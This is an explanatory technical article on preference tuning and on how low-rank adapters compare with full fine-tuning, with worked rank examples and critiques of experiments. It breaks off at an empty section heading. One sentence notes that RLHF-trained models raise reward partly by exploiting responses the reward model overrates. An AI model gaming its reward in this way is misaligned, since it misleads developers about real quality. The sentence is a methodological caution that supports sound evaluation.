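# Low-rank adapters and the effective rank of weight changes in preference tuning

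## Preference tuning, weight deltas and low-rank adapters

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. Both stages change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Most of these weights sit in large rectangular matrices. A matrix's weight delta, written $\Delta W$, is its value after a training stage minus its value before.

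Developers can update every weight in a model (full fine-tuning) or use a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which limits the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. LoRA often performs as well as full fine-tuning, even though the weight changes, or deltas, from full fine-tuning seem to use nearly every direction.

### The stages after pretraining

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce those responses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

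Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically starts from the SFT model. The model writes two responses to a prompt $x$, and a person or another AI system marks the better one. From many such comparisons a second network, the reward model, learns to give each response $y$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ equals $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of 2 means a preference 88% of the time. The language model then trains to make this quantity large:

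$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy (the model being trained), $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, the KL term measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the frozen copy's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalised. The standard optimiser is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It computes the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and clips that ratio so that pushing it far from 1 brings no further gain (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3 and named the resulting models InstructGPT.

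Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has a known best solution, a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Read backwards, this means that every policy implies a reward, namely $\beta \log (\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in any comparison of two responses to the same prompt. Write $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ for the probability of a response under the model in training, divided by its probability under the frozen reference. Substituting the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula then gives the DPO loss:

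$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log\rho(y_w) - \beta \log\rho(y_l)\big)\right]$$

The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ holds triples of a prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over these triples. Before the first training step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair contributes a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by widening the margin between the two log-ratios. Pairs get the most weight in the gradient when the implied reward is higher for the rejected response, and little weight when it is much higher for the preferred response.

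Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards responses that pass a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, instead of relying on judgement. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, introduced it under that name as a final stage after SFT and preference tuning. A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their rewards to estimate the expected reward, whereas PPO needs an extra network for that estimate. In the version given in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The algorithm then calculates each response's "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two responses out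 of four are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the prompt gives no reward signal. GRPO also keeps only two sets of model weights in memory, while PPO keeps three, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Developers combine these stages in different ways. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained their open reasoning model with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and trained another variant with reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used about 2.3 million examples for SFT and about 200,000 pairs for DPO, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Apertus 1.5, one of the open models in *Represented but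 misread* (2026), went through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. A weight delta is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which two checkpoints it compares. When DPO directly follows SFT, its delta is the DPO checkpoint minus the SFT checkpoint, so it excludes the changes from SFT.

### Rank and singular values

A weight matrix multiplies an input vector to produce an output vector. Its rank is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. A 4096 × 4096 matrix can have a rank of up to 4096, but if every row is a multiple of a single row, the rank is 1.

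Rank is a whole-number count and ignores how strong the directions are. The singular value decomposition (SVD) supplies the strengths. It splits any matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces, each of which takes one input direction, turns it into one output direction and multiplies it by a strength, the singular value. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. Take a delta with two rows and two columns:

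$$\begin{pmatrix}2.1 & 1.9\\ 1.9 & 2.1\end{pmatrix} = 4\cdot\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix} + 0.2\cdot\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 4 and 0.2. Both are nonzero, so the matrix has rank 2, the maximum for its size. The usual measure of a direction's share is its energy, which is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. The stronger direction's energy is 16/16.04, or 99.75%. Truncating the finished delta, which here means keeping only the stronger direction, leaves a matrix in which every entry is 2.

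A matrix can have full rank and still be, for many purposes, a rank-1 matrix plus a small perturbation. Rank alone does not distinguish it from a matrix whose singular values are all equal.

### How a low-rank adapter works

LoRA fixes the rank of the change in advance. The original weight matrix $W$ stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

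$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The product $BA$ reduces each input to $r$ numbers before producing an output, so the rank of the change cannot exceed $r$, the adapter rank. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method, filled $A$ with random values and $B$ with zeros, so that the adapted model starts out identical to the original. The constant $\alpha$ scales the change, and dividing by $r$ reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an extensive comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, used $\alpha = 32$ throughout. After training, the developer can add the change to $W$, so the model runs as fast as the original.

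For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, a rank-$r$ adapter has $(m+n)r$ trainable numbers instead of $mn$ (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*). A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. Its adapter has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 trainable numbers at rank 8, one for every 256 entries in the full matrix, and 8,192 at rank 1. Hu and colleagues put rank-4 adapters on two kinds of attention matrix in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which cut the file required for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

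### Where the idea of low rank came from

The method grew out of work on intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of free parameters with which training can still reach a satisfactory solution. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) proposed estimating it by restricting training to $d$ random directions in the space of all the model's parameters and raising $d$ until the results are good enough. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied this to pretrained language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They measured $d_{90}$, the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million parameters, $d_{90}$ was 207 on a paraphrase recognition task and 774 on a much larger set of question pairs. Among the models they tested, larger ones tended to need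 fewer dimensions.

These numbers are striking, but 90% of full-training performance is a lenient threshold on a yes-or-no task, where guessing already scores fairly well. If full training reaches 85% accuracy, for example, 76.5% counts as a success. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that the estimate also depends on the chosen tolerance and optimiser.

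A low intrinsic dimension does not imply a low-rank weight change. Within any one weight matrix, a random direction in the space of all parameters is a random matrix, and random matrices almost always have full rank. A delta built by scaling such directions with only 207 free numbers can therefore have full rank in every layer. Aghajanyan and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can succeed with few free parameters, which leaves open what rank each matrix's change must have.

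Hu and colleagues hypothesized that if fine-tuning needs few dimensions, the change to each matrix might have a low "intrinsic rank". They tested this by varying the adapter rank on GPT-3. On WikiSQL, a task of turning questions into database queries, adapters on the query and value matrices (two of the four kinds in an attention layer) scored 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning, with random variation of about half a point. Adapters on the query matrices alone did worse at every rank, scoring 68.8% at rank 1 and at most 70.5%, so the choice of matrices mattered more than the rank. Trained adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 shared their strongest direction and little else, and the team suggested that the remaining directions were mostly noise.

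Hu and colleagues concluded from this that the change in weights may well have very low rank. But both pieces of evidence come from adapters whose rank the experimenters had capped, so neither measures the weight change that full fine-tuning produces. Hu and colleagues also didn't expect a small rank to work for every task. They noted that a task in a language absent from pretraining could well require retraining the whole model. Their tasks were also supervised, and *Structure Over Scale* (2026) argues that the low-dimensional picture is based on supervised fine-tuning and disputes that it holds for RLVR.

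### Three questions about rank

Talk of "low-rank" tuning can refer to any of three questions.

- Training under a rank limit: does a model trained with a low-rank adapter become as good as one trained without the limit?
- The rank of an unconstrained delta: when every weight may change, how many directions does the change use, and how strongly?
- Truncation of a finished delta: after full fine-tuning, can one discard all but the strongest few directions and keep the behaviour?

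A toy case shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a task only requires a 2 by 2 delta to map the input (1, 1) to the output (4, 4). Each of the following deltas does this exactly.

| Rows of the delta | Rank | Singular values | Output for (1, 1) | Output after truncation to the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) and (2, 2) | 1 | 4 and 0 | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| (2.1, 1.9) and (1.9, 2.1) | 2 | 4 and 0.2 | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
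| (5, −1) and (−1, 5) | 2 | 6 and 4 | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |

Training with a rank-1 adapter can succeed because the matrix of 2s satisfies the task. That success does not show which delta full fine-tuning would reach, since the other deltas satisfy the task equally well. Truncating to rank 1 is harmless for the rank-2 delta with singular values 4 and 0.2, but it ruins the rank-2 delta with singular values 6 and 4, because the strongest direction of that delta is irrelevant to the task. A direction with a tiny share of the energy can still matter. If the task also required the input (1, −1) to produce (0.2, −0.2), truncating the delta with singular values 4 and 0.2 would lose that behaviour while keeping 99.75% of the energy.

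The one real link between truncating a delta and training an adapter is that if a truncated delta works as well as the whole, a good low-rank delta exists. An adapter trained from scratch still may not find it, because gradient steps on $B$ and $A$ follow a different path from gradient steps on $W$. A failure of truncation proves very little about adapters, because their training never has to pass through the full-rank solution.

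Papers sometimes conflate these questions. For example, *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) cites a truncation finding, that the gains from reinforcement learning lie mainly in the strongest direction of the update, and treats the success of small adapters as a further sign of the "low-rank property of RLVR". Both findings may be true, but they need separate evidence.

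The confusion matters because two results seem to conflict. Thinking Machines found that rank 1 adapters can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that the deltas of fully fine-tuned models, including those trained with DPO, had over 99% of the maximum rank, which is more than 4,050 for a 4096 by 4096 matrix.

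## Low-rank adapters against full fine-tuning in RLHF and DPO

The claim that a low-rank adapter matches full fine-tuning needs a definition before anyone can test it. An adapter of rank $r$ is sufficient for a task if it reaches the score of full fine-tuning, within the noise of the evaluation, when the experimenter has tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The learning rate, $\eta$, sets the size of each training step. Write $S_r(\eta)$ for the expected score with a rank-$r$ adapter and $S_{\mathrm{full}}(\eta)$ for the expected score with full fine-tuning. Rank $r$ is sufficient if

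$$\max_{\eta} S_{\mathrm{full}}(\eta) - \max_{\eta} S_r(\eta) \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest difference that the evaluation can reliably detect.

This definition is too easy to satisfy with a noisy test, because a noisy test has a large $\delta$. The remedy is to compare $\delta$ with the gain from training. If preference tuning raises a win rate from 37% to 47%, a test with an error of 5 points cannot distinguish an adapter that achieves the whole gain from one that achieves half of it.

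### What a fair test needs

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) comes close to a fair test, although its task is prompt-safety classification, not preference tuning. Its main experiment trained 15 models with each method, each from a different random seed, and used a margin of 2 percentage points. Full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%, a lead of 2.06 points (90% confidence interval 1.17 to 2.95). The interval excludes zero, so full fine-tuning was better, but it includes 2, so 15 runs per method were not enough to show whether the lead was larger than the margin. Most comparisons in preference tuning have far fewer runs.

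Those runs used learning rates fixed in advance. When the experimenters then varied the rate, both methods did best at a quarter of the preset value. At the preset rates, LoRA scored 3.4 points below its best result and full fine-tuning only 0.2 points below its own. LoRA's drop was larger than the measured gap between the methods. The preset rates (0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning) had the tenfold ratio that practitioners often recommend, and the best rates had the same ratio.

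Comparisons between ranks have the same problem. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found that in supervised fine-tuning the best learning rate falls as the rank rises, provided the multiplier on $BA$ stays constant. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) searched for the best rate at each rank from 2 to 512. With the standard Adam optimiser on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, the best rate fell from 0.001 at rank 2 to 0.00007 at rank 512. Comparing all ranks at 0.001 would therefore put the high ranks at a disadvantage, and using 0.00007 instead could reverse the apparent effect of rank.

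How much poor tuning matters depends on the result of the comparison. If an untuned adapter matches a well-tuned full fine-tuning run, the finding is still valid, because better tuning could only have helped the adapter. If the untuned adapter does worse, the result is weak evidence about rank, because poor tuning could also explain the gap. If it matches a full run that was also untuned, both may be well short of their best performance.

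The score should also come from a judge other than the reward model used in training. RLHF trains models to increase their reward, which they do partly by finding responses that the reward model overrates. Two models could earn the same reward even if one exploits the reward model's mistakes much more than the other.

### RLHF with PPO

The best-known early comparison, *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023), is small. It used LLaMA 7B and AlpacaFarm, an open platform for RLHF experiments whose developers had already released an SFT model, a reward model and a PPO-trained model. Sun and colleagues used the SFT and reward models to rerun the PPO stage with rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices, and the run needed two A100 GPUs instead of eight. A pool of language models that included GPT-4 scored each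 model by comparing its answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Model | KL penalty during PPO | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public SFT checkpoint | no PPO | 37.0 |
| Public PPO checkpoint, full fine-tuning | clamped at zero | 46.7 |
| Rank-8 LoRA | clamped at zero | 47.5 ± 0.2 |
| Rank-8 LoRA | unclamped | 46.7 ± 0.02 |
| Rank-8 LoRA | none | 48.2 ± 0.1 |
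| Rank-8 LoRA | replaced by Jensen-Shannon divergence | 49.8 ± 0.3 |

The headline comparison is between LoRA without a KL penalty, at 48.2, and full fine-tuning with one, at 46.7, so both the training method and the penalty differ. When both models trained with the same clamped penalty, a version of the KL term that never drops below zero, LoRA scored 47.5 against 46.7 for full fine-tuning. Those two models still differed in training length, with 100 steps for LoRA and the equivalent of 40 for full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues had no eight-GPU machine, so they downloaded the public PPO checkpoint for full fine-tuning and rescored it themselves.

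The error bars cover variation across three training runs but leave out most of the uncertainty from using only 805 instructions. That uncertainty is about 1.8 points for a win rate near 50%, if each comparison is an independent coin toss. The difference between the models is probably less noisy than that because both answered the same instructions, but a lead of 0.8 points is still small. The safe conclusion is that rank 8 caused no visible loss compared with one respectable full fine-tuning run.

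Sun and colleagues set the scaling constant $\alpha$ to 64. With their software's default of 1, the win rate was about 6 points lower. PPO with the clamped penalty had gained 10.5 points over SFT, so a poor choice of scale removed more than half of that gain at the same rank. Someone who ran only the default might have concluded that rank 8 was too small.

### Reward models and policies at Google

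Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained the fully fine-tuned models themselves and covered many more tasks. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for both the reward model and the policy, using three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and the vision-language model Gemini Pro. They applied the adapters to the attention matrices.

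Most of the reward model results are pairwise accuracies, the share of response pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. On PaLM 2 S, the largest of the three sizes, rank-4 adapters scored 78.7% on harmlessness against 76.6% for full fine-tuning, 82.2% on helpfulness against 83.2%, and 79.7% on summaries of Reddit posts against 78.7%. On UI automation, where the model classifies an action on a phone screen as correct or incorrect, they scored 91.2% against 93.1%. Even rank-1 adapters stayed within 2.3 points of full fine-tuning on all four tasks.

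The harmlessness scores are 76.0, 78.7, 79.1 and 75.0 for ranks 1, 4, 8 and 16. There is no obvious reason for rank 16 to be 4 points worse than rank 8, so differences of a few points on this task are probably noise. Only the UI automation score rises steadily with rank, from 90.8% to 92.2%, and full fine-tuning still scores higher on that task.

Sidahmed and colleagues trained the policies with a REINFORCE algorithm, which is related to PPO but simpler, and held the reward model fixed for each dataset. A larger model, PaLM 2 L, then judged the responses, which meets the requirement for a separate judge. The team checked its judgments against human feedback on 50 samples. Harmlessness is scored as the share of responses judged harmless, helpfulness and summaries as a win rate against a baseline, and UI automation as the share of actions judged correct.

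| Task, PaLM 2 S | SFT only | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 75.5 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 96.4 | 96.6 |
| Helpfulness | 50 | 57.9 | 60.1 | 58.3 | 61.3 | 63.0 |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 85 | 84.2 | 85.7 | 86.5 | 87 |
| Message summaries | 50 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 73.4 | 75.5 | 73.2 |
| UI automation | 77.7 | 77.7 | 84.5 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 81.6 |

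The share of full fine-tuning's improvement over SFT that each adapter achieved matters more than the raw gaps, which look small. On harmlessness and both kinds of summary, rank 1 achieved at least 94% of the gain from full fine-tuning. On helpfulness, it achieved 7.9 points out of 13, or 61%, and rank 16 achieved 87%. On UI automation, rank 1 gained nothing over SFT, while rank 16 gained more than twice as much as full fine-tuning.

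Sidahmed and colleagues write in their discussion that policies improve as the rank rises, but in the caption of their results table they write that rank makes no significant difference. The results could support either claim. Rank 16 beats rank 1 on four of the five tasks, but the margins are at most 3.4 points except on UI automation, and the table gives a single value per setting with no error bars. Rank 1 has little practical advantage here, since the team found that memory use and speed barely depend on rank.

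Adapters fell short of full fine-tuning most clearly on answering questions about images. Full fine-tuning improved Gemini Pro's accuracy by 5.5 points over SFT, compared with 3.0 points for rank 1 and 3.9 for rank 32, the highest rank tested. Rank 32 therefore kept 71% of the gain, which does not meet the definition of sufficiency unless the evaluation is much noisier than it looks.

The smallest model, PaLM 2 XXS, also did worse with adapters on Reddit summaries. Its win rate rose from 16.0% to 48.4% with full fine-tuning but only to 31.7% with a rank-16 adapter, less than half the gain. Sidahmed and colleagues describe the model's policies as falling "marginally short", which is fair for most of the tasks but understates the gap on this one. The gap may be because a small model must change more to learn the task, and the team did find adapters more competitive on larger models.

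One result in the opposite direction suggests caution about all of these gaps. On UI automation with the middle size, PaLM 2 XS, the adapter scored 69.4% and full fine-tuning only 52.4%, barely above the SFT score of 48.5%. Full fine-tuning can reach any weights that an adapter can, so the 17-point deficit more likely means that the full run went badly, because of an unsuitable learning rate or bad luck. A milder version of the same problem may make the adapters look better than they are on other tasks. The main text describes sweeps over model size and rank but mentions none over the learning rate.

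### DPO

Direct comparisons of low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning at the same model size seem to be scarce for DPO, although they should be easier to run there because training without sampling takes little compute. The most striking result about rank 1 comes from an experiment with no full fine-tuning run to compare against.

That result comes from *LoRTA* (Hounie, Kanatsoulis and colleagues, 2024), which compresses LoRA further. LoRTA represents the changes to all the adapted matrices jointly, as a single multi-dimensional array of low rank, whereas LoRA gives each adapted matrix in each layer its own $A$ and $B$. At rank 1, every adapted matrix shares one input direction and one output pattern. Training learns both, along with how strongly they apply to each attention head, layer and kind of matrix.

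Hounie and colleagues ran DPO on Llama-2-7B for one pass over a cleaned version of Intel's Orca preference pairs. Rank-1 LoRA, with 524,000 trainable parameters, reached a loss of 0.44 on held-out pairs, compared with 0.69 for an untrained DPO model. Rank-1 LoRTA, with about 4,000, reached 0.43. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 open-ended questions from 1 to 10, LoRA scored 4.08 and LoRTA 4.14, a negligible difference.

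Training 4,000 parameters can therefore get a 7-billion-parameter model most of the way to the result of rank-1 LoRA. We don't know whether a loss of 0.44 is close to the best possible on these pairs or whether full fine-tuning would have reached a lower one, such as 0.35.

Hounie and colleagues also report that increasing LoRTA's rank did not help. Its held-out loss moved up and down as the rank changed, and at rank 2 it was worse than that of rank-1 LoRA. A higher-rank adapter can represent anything that a lower-rank one can, so the extra loss must come from optimisation or overfitting. All the runs used a learning rate of 0.00005, and the team suggested that more tuning might make the results more stable. This is weak evidence that extra rank is useless in DPO.

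They also tried to compress rank-8 LoRA adapters after training them on the preference task, by rewriting each one in a form that shares structure across attention heads. The relative error averaged 0.83, which made the compressed adapters useless, although training in an even more compact form from the start had worked well. The compression limited the rank of a multi-dimensional array, not the matrix rank, which was already at most 8 for each LoRA change.

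Papers on DPO often use full fine-tuning for a small model and LoRA for a large one, because full fine-tuning of the large model takes too much computing power. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) did this in *BA-DPO*, which studied whether DPO picks up annotators' irrelevant preferences. In one dataset, they ended each response with a signature and had simulated annotators favour names associated with particular groups. The model had signed evenly across groups before training, but standard DPO raised the probability of the favoured kind of name to 0.96. Their correction removed 81% to 95% of that shift, and it helped both with full fine-tuning at 0.5 billion parameters and with LoRA at 8 billion.

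Because method and model size changed together, the results don't show how much an adapter loses. But Ferrara and colleagues found that models trained with DPO learned the bias in every setting they tested, so a rank limit evidently does not stop a model from learning a preference its developers don't want.

Adapter placement matters in DPO as well. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025) held the number of trainable LoRA parameters fixed and compared adapters in the middle layers with adapters spread across all layers. The middle layers gave a lower held-out DPO loss on both models tested. If the adapted matrices are of the same kinds, a fixed parameter budget allows a higher rank in a few layers or a lower rank in all of them, so the effects of placement and rank are hard to separate. The effect on the models' responses was less consistent and depended on the model, which is a reason to be wary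 of judging success by DPO loss alone. The same caution applies to the LoRTA comparison, although the MT-Bench results there were in line with the loss.

None of these preference-tuning comparisons documents separate learning-rate sweeps for the adapter and full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues did no full fine-tuning run of their own. Sidahmed and colleagues ran both methods but describe no such sweeps in their main text. Hounie and colleagues did not include full fine-tuning in their DPO test, and Ferrara and colleagues' main experiments used the two methods on models of different sizes. Small adapters clearly capture much of the benefit of preference tuning, and on several tasks nearly all of it. Strict sufficiency is plausible for those tasks, but these experiments have not established it.

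### Whether the rank limit acts as a regulariser

A stronger claim is that the limit on rank can improve training. RLHF uses a KL penalty as a regulariser, which means it keeps the model from fitting its training signal too closely. If a low-rank adapter already keeps the policy close to the reference model, the penalty is redundant, and developers can save compute by not calculating the reference model's probabilities.

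Sun and colleagues found that removing the penalty raised their win rate from 47.5% to 48.2%. From this they conjectured that LoRA regularises by freezing most of the model, including the feed-forward layers between the attention layers. They said a proper check would need full fine-tuning without a penalty, which they lacked the resources to run.

Their conjecture is about which weights can change, not the rank of the change. The two could be separated by training only the attention matrices at full rank, which would freeze the same layers, or by putting a low-rank adapter on every matrix, which would freeze none. Sun and colleagues tested neither, so any regularisation from their adapters might come from the frozen layers rather than the low rank.

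Their measurements also fit poorly with the idea that the adapter kept the policy close to the reference model. Without the penalty, divergence from the reference model by step 180 was six times as large as under the standard penalty. The win rate still stayed between 47% and 49%, so considerable drift evidently had little effect on the judges' choices. But win rates were highest at a divergence of roughly 0.05 to 0.12 per token and declined beyond that. In one run, the team rewarded the policy for diverging, and the rank-8 adapter diverged far enough for the reward to level off or fall.

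Rank limits the number of directions in a weight change but not its size. A rank-1 delta multiplied by a thousand is still rank 1, although the model it produces may be ruined. A low-rank adapter can therefore limit how far a policy moves only through the way training proceeds, for example because the adapter starts at zero and takes too few steps to get very far.

Some of the evidence on factual accuracy is more favourable to the claim. Sun and colleagues had the models write short biographies and measured the share of individual facts that were correct. The SFT model scored 39.7%, the public PPO checkpoint 34.5% and the LoRA model with a KL penalty 39.4%. The LoRA model also wrote much shorter answers, 171 tokens against 248, which left less room for errors. But LoRA without the penalty wrote 218 tokens and still scored 38.4%, so length probably doesn't explain the whole difference. It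 is hard to tell what else contributed, because there was only one full checkpoint and it had trained for a different number of steps.

Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, supplied the missing arm, though on mathematics problems and not on preferences. They also offered a theory. For a network with a single layer and simple gradient steps, they derived a ceiling on the divergence between the trained policy and the reference:

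$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \mu(r)\,e^{\mu(r)}, \qquad \mu(r) = \sqrt{rk}\,\big(\|B_0\|\,\|\Delta A_t\| + \|A_0\|\,\|\Delta B_t\|\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of inputs, $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the adapter's starting matrices, $\Delta A_t$ and $\Delta B_t$ are their changes after $t$ steps, and the double bars denote a matrix's largest singular value. The changes in $A$ and $B$ limit how far the layer's outputs can shift, which limits the change in log-probabilities and therefore the divergence. The upper bound on the divergence rises with rank because of the factor $\sqrt{r}$.

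Rottman and colleagues present this as intuition, not as a guarantee for real language models, and it is shaky even as intuition. They get the $\sqrt{r}$ by using the combined size of all a matrix's singular values to bound its effect on an input. But the largest singular value alone bounds how much a matrix can stretch any input, so the same steps give a valid bound without $\sqrt{r}$. Rank could then affect the bound only through the magnitudes of the matrices. Even a bound that rises with rank wouldn't show that the divergence rises too. The derivation also assumes that $A$ and $B$ both start out random, whereas the original LoRA recipe starts $B$ at zero, which removes the first term in the bracket.

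The argument therefore depends on the experiments. Rottman and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model and 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models with GRPO for 300 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used ranks from 4 to 128, with and without a KL penalty. Divergence grew with rank in all three families and was about ten times as large at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below. Removing the penalty had little effect on accuracy. Averaged over ranks, the GSM8K score changed by −0.04 points for Qwen, +0.20 for Llama and +1.49 for Gemma.

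They then compared a rank-16 adapter with full fine-tuning on Gemma, with and without the penalty. Both adapter runs stayed about an order of magnitude closer to the reference model than the corresponding full fine-tuning runs. The adapter's reward finished just below 4.0 in both runs. Full fine-tuning finished at 3.0 with the penalty and collapsed to zero without it.

This is the most direct evidence that adapters make training more stable, but the learning rate is an obvious alternative explanation. The study kept its hyperparameters fixed, with a learning rate of 0.000005. If full fine-tuning does best at about a tenth of LoRA's rate, a rate that suits the adapter is far too high for the full model, and one would expect a collapse. Full fine-tuning also trailed the adapter when it had the penalty, which is consistent with this explanation.

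The same objection applies to the finding that divergence grows with rank. In supervised fine-tuning, the best learning rate falls as rank rises, at least with a constant multiplier, which suggests that higher-rank adapters take larger effective steps at a fixed learning rate. Larger steps would move the policy further from the reference even if the number of directions itself had no effect. Each setting also used a single random seed.

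Gemma's results count slightly against the idea that tighter constraints are better. Without the penalty, its GSM8K accuracy rose with every increase in rank, from 48.22% at rank 4 to 52.31% at rank 128, so the adapters that drifted furthest did best. This trend disappeared with the penalty, and it did not appear on MATH-500, a second mathematics test. Separating the effect of rank from that of step size would require giving each method its own best learning rate and comparing scores at equal divergence from the reference model, which neither Sun and colleagues nor Rottman and colleagues did.

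## How much information preferences and rewards carry into the weights

Small adapters might do well because preference tuning and reinforcement learning give a model very little to learn. To quantify this idea, Thinking Machines compared the information a training run can supply with the information an adapter can store. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

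### One bit per episode

An episode is one sampled response $\tau$ together with its reward. In REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, each episode contributes an update of the form

$$G = S \cdot \mathrm{Adv}, \qquad S = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

The score function $S$ is the direction in weight space that makes the response more likely. The advantage is a single number for the whole response, as in GRPO.

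Now treat the reward function $R$ as the unknown that training has to learn about. The model writes its response before anything scores it, so $S$ holds no information about $R$ beyond what earlier training already revealed. Whatever $G$ reveals about $R$ must come through the advantage. The data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message cannot add information to it, then gives

$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le I(\mathrm{Adv}; R \mid S, \text{history}) \le H(\mathrm{Adv})$$

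The mutual information $I(G;R)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $G$ reduces the uncertainty about $R$, and the entropy $H(\mathrm{Adv})$ is the average information in the advantage. If a response can only be right or wrong, this entropy is at most one bit. Because each step conditions on the history, the limits for individual episodes add up, and $N$ episodes convey at most $N$ bits. A GRPO group of $k$ responses has $k$ rewards, so it conveys at most $k$ bits.

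An episode can convey a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, the limit is 0.47 bits per episode. At 1% the limit is 0.08 bits, and a model that never succeeds learns nothing.

Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. Thinking Machines also predicted that a low-rank adapter could replicate the result of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained on 5.3 million episodes (10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question). That is more episodes than the Llama adapter has parameters, but an adapter of the same rank would have more parameters on DeepSeek's far larger model.

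Supervised data contains much more information than rewards do. The loss on ordinary text is around one bit per token, so 10,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each take about 10 million bits to memorise. The same number of reinforcement learning episodes conveys at most 10,000 bits. A model can learn from a dataset without memorising it, though, so the supervised figure overstates how much information the model needs to store.

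Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* cites the figure of one bit per episode as a reason to use small ranks in reinforcement learning.

### What an adapter can store

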